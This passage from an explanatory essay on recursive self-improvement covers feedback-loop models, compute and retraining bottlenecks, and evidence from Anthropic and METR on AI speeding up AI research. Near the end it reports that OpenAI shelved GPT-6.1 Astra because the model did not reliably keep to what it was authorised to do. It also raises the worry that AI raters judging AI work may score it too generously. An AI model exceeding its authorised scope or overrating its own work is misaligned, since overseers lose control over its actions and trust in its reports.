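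Feedback loops that are too weak to produce singular growth alone can be strong enough together. In an invented example, λ is 0.8 and β is 1, so r is 0.8 and software progress slows down on its own. If each doubling of software efficiency also leads to 25% more computing power, research labour rises by a factor of 2.5 instead of 2. After allowing for crowding, this makes research 2.08 times as productive, but ideas also become harder to find, which halves productivity. The growth rate therefore rises by 4% with each doubling, which is enough for singular growth if it continues.

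The simulation depends on how quickly each sector responds, because new chips can't help with research until they are made. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for the production of more chips. The chip production loop is therefore the most likely to keep accelerating, but it is also one of the slowest because it requires new factories.

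A later study, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimates the size of the jump from software alone. It gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within a year, and about a 20% chance for at least ten years of progress. These results come from many random runs of a model whose main inputs are also guesses:

- Full automation speeds up progress by between 2 and 32 times at first.
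- There is a 60% chance that progress then accelerates further.
- Efficiency can rise by between 6 and 16 factors of ten before it reaches its limits.

The percentages are best read as consequences of those assumptions. They are still informative, because even assumptions that allow a 40% chance of a fizzle make a large jump more likely than not.

### Whether scarce computing power would block it

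All of these estimates of r come from periods when researchers' computing power was growing. If progress depended on that growth, a laboratory with millions of AI researchers but no more computers than before might achieve much less than the model predicts. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a heated debate on this point.

Researchers need computing power for experiments, and some algorithms only become useful at a large scale. Each increase in computing power may have given researchers a new supply of easy discoveries, such as methods that would have been pointless on smaller machines. If the hardware stayed fixed, that supply would run out. Chan and colleagues add that a shortage of data could also slow software progress.

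Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. For example, a laboratory with 1,000 units of computing power can run 100 experiments at once if a typical experiment takes 10 units. If training becomes twice as efficient, each experiment takes 5 units and the laboratory can run 200.

This works only if experiments of the same size remain useful. If the laboratory uses its savings to train larger models, and only experiments on those larger models reveal how to improve them, each experiment might still take 10 units. The laboratory could still run only 100 experiments, however efficient its software became. The dispute is therefore largely about how well experiments on small models predict the results of large ones.

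There is some evidence that results from small models can be used to predict a good deal about large ones. OpenAI accurately forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. But forecasting how well a known method will perform on a larger scale is easier than finding out which new method will be best there, because a method that improves small models may not help large ones.

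AI systems doing research could also waste fewer experiments. They could check every design for mistakes, stop a run as soon as the result was clear, and analyse each result more thoroughly than people have time to. They could concentrate on changes to tools and instructions, which take little computing power to test. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI systems might replace machine learning with a method that needs far fewer experiments, though nobody knows whether such a method exists.

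After weighing these points, they lower their best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. The new range includes both a fizzle and an explosion, so by their figures the shortage of computing power could decide the outcome.

The shortage might not last, either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a loop in which more capable AI raises economic output, and the extra output pays for computing power and data. Davidson and his co-authors likewise find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Such growth could keep a shortage from being permanent, but it doesn't help a laboratory that needs more computers this month.

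### Whether retraining would block it

Training a leading model can take months. If every successor has to be trained from scratch, a laboratory may have to wait months to combine its good ideas in one system, no matter how many it has.

Giving models better tools or a shorter period of extra training can avoid the delay of full retraining. The archive-based systems that rewrote their own tools improved this way. But Ord doubts that such quick loops could continue for long if the underlying model stayed the same.

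The other way is to make training faster. Eth and Davidson imagine a training run that takes two months, followed by a thirty-fold gain in training efficiency. A laboratory could use a factor of three to shorten the run to about 20 days, and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. If it did this repeatedly, runs would keep getting shorter while models kept getting better. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

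However, the laboratory has to divide each efficiency gain between making runs faster and making models more capable. Some parts of the process may also be hard to shorten, such as moving data between chips and testing the finished model. Eth and Davidson accept that runs might stop getting shorter. Even a short minimum run time would change the kind of growth that is possible.

### Generation time

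The equation for dA/dt assumes that each improvement can be used for research immediately. Ord argues that this makes singular growth look easier to achieve than it is, because real AI systems improve in steps.

If an AI's score, A, starts at 1 and improves continuously according to dA/dt = A², with time in years, it becomes infinite after one year. If the laboratory instead puts its improvements into use once a year, so that each year's gain equals the square of A at the start of that year, the first six scores are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The score still grows extremely fast, but it is finite every year.

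In this example, doubling takes a year at first and averages about five weeks during the fifth year. The *generation time*, which is how long one trip round the loop takes, stays at one year throughout. Ord warns against confusing the two measures, because doubling times can shrink towards zero even when there is no prospect of singular growth.

He proves exactly what singular growth requires when progress comes in steps. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth trip round the loop and ΔAₙ the amount it adds to A. Growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

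1. The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
2. The sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows beyond every limit.

The first condition allows infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time, and the second ensures that capability eventually exceeds any given level over those generations. Meeting one condition, by however wide a margin, does not make up for failing the other.

A lineage of AI designs can fit infinitely many generations into a finite time only if the generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. If the nth generation takes 2/n years, the times approach zero (2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 and so on), but their sum grows without limit. If it takes 2/n² years, the times are 2, 0.5, 0.22, 0.13 and so on, and all of them together take about 3.3 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec, extending Solomonoff's work, found that machines would reach a singularity if their speed rose with the square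 of the generation number, but not if it rose only in proportion to that number.

The condition on gains is much easier to meet. A lineage that adds one point each time satisfies it, and so does one that adds a point, then half a point, then a third of a point, and so on. The theorem doesn't require every successor to beat its predecessor. A lineage that alternately gains two points and loses one would still rise beyond every limit. If its generations were short enough, its growth would be singular even though half of its systems were worse than their predecessors.

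### Solomonoff's calculation with a floor

Solomonoff's 1985 calculation, described earlier, meets both conditions. In it, computer speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, passing every finite level by year four. The doublings get shorter because the AI researchers run on the machines they improve.

Ord expects every real improvement loop to have some minimum length, however much AI shortens it. Developing a replacement for the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Improving pretraining takes months. Changing the software around a model can take seconds, but this affects only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

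If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four still take two years, one year, six months and three months, and every later one takes three months.

| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.5 years | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3.75 years | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | Above every finite level | 32 times |
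| 5 years | – | 512 times |

With the minimum, growth becomes exponential after three and a half years and never reaches a singularity. But the machines then get 16 times faster every year, whereas their first doubling in speed took two years. The consequences might not be much easier to prepare for than those of a singularity.

The length of the minimum matters more as time goes on. If the minimum is one year, machines are 8 times as fast as at the start after four years, and 16 times after five. If it is one month, they are 64 times as fast after four years and about 262,000 times after five. Any sensible forecast of gains that large would have to account for physical limits, but the calculation shows how much can depend on whether a laboratory can shorten its slowest step from three months to one month.

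Ord thinks a real explosion might follow a similar course. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again, at a much faster rate, until it slows as capability approaches a ceiling. The limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data could set that ceiling well below the most intelligent system that physics allows.

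Whether such a course counts as an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the term only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. It uses *self-sustaining acceleration* for AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. Growth with a minimum generation time can't meet the paper's definition of an intelligence explosion, but it could meet the older one, a rapid rise to far beyond human intelligence.

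### Why a short record can't settle it

In the table for Solomonoff's calculation, both lineages have the same speed for the first three years and nine months. An observer with perfect measurements from that period could not tell them apart, although only one ever reaches a singularity, three months later.

Ord's conditions depend on the sum of all the generation times and the sum of all the gains, so progress over any limited period can't show whether either condition is met. A lineage that looks slow could speed up later, and one that seems to be heading for a singularity could reach a minimum generation time or a ceiling.

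Estimates of r have the same problem. A value above 1 means software research had increasing returns over the period measured. For growth to run away, r would have to stay above 1 over a very large range. Eth and Davidson expect it to fall to zero eventually, as software approaches the limit of what fixed hardware allows. They see no reason for that limit to be only slightly above the first fully automated systems, but nobody has measured how far above them it is.

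Measurement error is a further problem when the true value of r is close to the dividing line. If the first doubling takes one month, the tenth takes about six weeks when r is 0.95 and about three weeks when r is 1.05. The range for image recognition, 0.8 to 2.4, is far too wide to distinguish these cases.

Ord still regards returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against it. He recommends also tracking how the returns change over time, and how quickly and how far generation times fall. Outsiders can't easily observe generation times, so he suggests governments could require leading AI companies to report them, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

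## What AI systems that help build AI show so far

A few years of data can show whether newer AI systems are better at AI research than older ones and whether their help speeds up the research, but can't settle whether AI progress will run away. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and usually did the measuring itself.

### Newer models on the same task

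Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an experiment the company repeats every time it releases a model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

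Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it doesn't show that Claude could speed up the training of a real model by that much. The comparison between models is more informative because they all had the same task and the same easy improvements available. The human figure is less useful because it doesn't show how fast a person could make the code given a month.

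The task has a fixed goal and an automatic score, which much of AI research lacks. To measure judgement, Anthropic picked out 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, from records of its researchers working with Claude. It showed models the work up to each point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%.

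Anthropic had chosen moments when the human left room for improvement. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If researchers choose poorly at one decision in five, a model that beats them at 64% of those decisions and 20% of the rest would have the better idea about 29% of the time, so a laboratory would do worse if it always followed the model. The rise from 51% to 64% is still some evidence of improving judgement, provided that Claude judges Claude models' suggestions fairly.

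The premise that later systems are better at AI research therefore has strong support for tasks whose results a program can check, but much weaker support for choosing what to do next.

### How much of the research AI does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures lines of code without accounting for their quality.

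In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does everything without a human. At AL3, AI does large pieces of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

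Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Its own models rated the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. If the models' ratings were too generous, the 26% could be too high. Generous ratings would less easily explain the whole increase since February, unless the rating models or the records also changed.

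AI could lead a quarter of the work without making research much faster. If the index measured shares of researchers' time, and AI cut the time for that 26% to nothing without helping with the rest, research would be about 35% faster. AI helps with much of the rest too, but people have to keep up with it. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study from October 2026, which found that AI agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Such an agent works for 12 minutes in an hour, so doubling its speed would save only six. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. Human review of code had become a bottleneck by June.

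### An improvement that reached the next model

The coding agents that edited their own tools left the underlying language model unchanged. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, affected the training of the models it runs on. It uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores the results with automatic tests, and builds further changes on the best versions. Genewein and colleagues include AlphaEvolve's faster methods of multiplying matrices and its improvements to chip circuits among recent AI achievements.

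Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up these multiplications in Gemini's training. Its developers reported that this made the multiplications 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

This is a direct example of an AI system improving the process that produces its successor, but the gain was small. It would take 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time. A shorter training run also doesn't make the next Gemini better at finding savings, unless Google uses the time saved to train a better model. The example therefore provides little evidence about whether each improvement makes the next one easier.

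### Whether progress has become faster

Anthropic's employees believe that AI has made them much more productive. In March 2026, the company asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, users of its most capable internal model put the figure at around 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, treated the October answers as very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), its reasons were that people had put little effort into their answers and that an individual gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

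METR's findings are the best outside evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

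The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The table lists METR's results alongside Anthropic's earlier estimates, some of which appeared in system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model and its tests.

| Source of the estimate | Basis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Company's own assessment | Faster, but by less than 2 times |
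| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | Company's own assessment | At least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | Company's own assessment | 1.7 times |
| METR, November 2026 | Benchmark scores, including those of unreleased Anthropic models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other choices of analysis | The same | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with every developer's models included | Benchmark scores | 1.4 times |

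METR offers two explanations for the low figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

The Opus 5.5 system card also found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. This is consistent with METR's doubling, which includes other causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

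Anthropic had been close to its early-warning threshold for automated research for some months. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) points out that a private version of the August report contained figures from which METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it matters because the threshold is part of Anthropic's safety commitments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

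Doubling the pace of AI progress without faster growth in computing power would be remarkable. Genewein and colleagues put the yearly growth behind AI progress at about 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms, which multiply to about 11 times. If the benchmark index rises by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in this total, doubling its pace with hardware and spending growing as before would require algorithms to improve about 34-fold a year instead of threefold. The growth figures are industry averages, and better training data could supply part of the gain. Still, the jump is large enough to suspect that the index exaggerates the speedup. METR acknowledges that it might, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check. It adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace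 look better by comparison.

Epoch AI's index has risen roughly steadily since 2024, by about 14 or 15 points a year. It tracks the best public model from any developer, so one company could speed up and catch its rivals without changing the trend. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. On that view, the evidence for sustained acceleration depends on unreleased models that outsiders can't test.

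Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, but a fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers had started using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer within the same few months. A new training method apparently raised the pace, while people were still doing most of the research.

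Outsiders can't easily decide between these explanations for Anthropic's recent progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers in both organisations are unsure how to interpret much of it. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

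Overall, AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic, though perhaps by much less than a factor of two. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself, but were getting stronger. METR's later result doesn't overturn their judgement, because they count acceleration as self-sustaining only if it continues without growth in outside inputs, and Anthropic's computing power was still growing. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

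### Research that is harder to score

In April 2026, Anthropic described a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared their findings with one another. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing power.

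The agents had roughly ten times as many working hours as the two people, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents were better researchers hour for hour. Humans also chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The transfer problem matters most for recursive self-improvement, because laboratories explore mainly with small models.

A second encouraging result came in August 2026, when Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had mitigated all ten failures they were asked to address. But working out which failures matter is a different task from mitigating known ones, which give a researcher a target and a way to recognise progress.

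In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions turned out much the same.

Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and people who have already answered a question themselves may judge another answer harshly. Still, the contrast with the other projects fits Anthropic's account, in which Claude matches or beats skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains far behind them at choosing goals.

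How much this gap would slow a lineage down depends on where progress comes from. If most of it comes from small changes, as Anthropic argues, AI systems with mediocre judgement could still do most of the work, and each human researcher could direct more of it. This argument is reasonable as long as the current approach keeps improving. If that approach stalled, rare breakthroughs would matter most, and there is little evidence that AI systems can produce them.

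### A successor that OpenAI held back

A developer can also reject a successor for reasons unrelated to its ability. In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

In Chalmers's terms, this is a defeater, and it isn't evidence that better systems are hard to build. Each system in a lineage could be more capable than the one before it, and progress could still be delayed if developers couldn't make those systems follow instructions.

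A model withheld from the public may still help build its successors, however, because the laboratory can go on using it in its own research. METR identified three recent Anthropic models that the public had never seen, and The Indian Express reports that unreleased models were behind the acceleration METR measured. To break the self-improvement loop, a developer would also have to stop using the model internally.

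### The premise that remains untested

Successive versions of the same general approach have steadily improved, which is good evidence that people can keep improving it, as Chalmers's extension premise requires, at least up to present levels of ability. His amplification premise, that machines more intelligent than any human would design still better ones, is untested. Even with today's less capable systems, people still make the most important decisions. McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Conitzer likewise thinks it unclear whether today's systems could design a significantly more capable successor alone.

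These figures also don't show a recursive gain in Sunehag's sense, which requires a successor to make a comparable improvement with less work. Anthropic's October study found that by August, agents directed by employees were working six times as many hours as the employees. Suppose a team that once did all its own work still puts in the same hours, and its agents work six times as many. The total hours have risen sevenfold, so if the team's progress has doubled, each improvement takes three and a half times as many hours as before. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, so the real change could be larger or smaller.

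Testing the proportionality thesis would require a different experiment. A laboratory could have two generations of its models each design a successor, with the same computers, data, time and human help. It could then check whether the percentage difference between the successors, on a suitable scale, is at least as large as the difference between the models that designed them. At full scale, this would take two expensive training runs, one of them directed by an outdated model. Using small models would make the experiment affordable, but the result might not apply to large ones.
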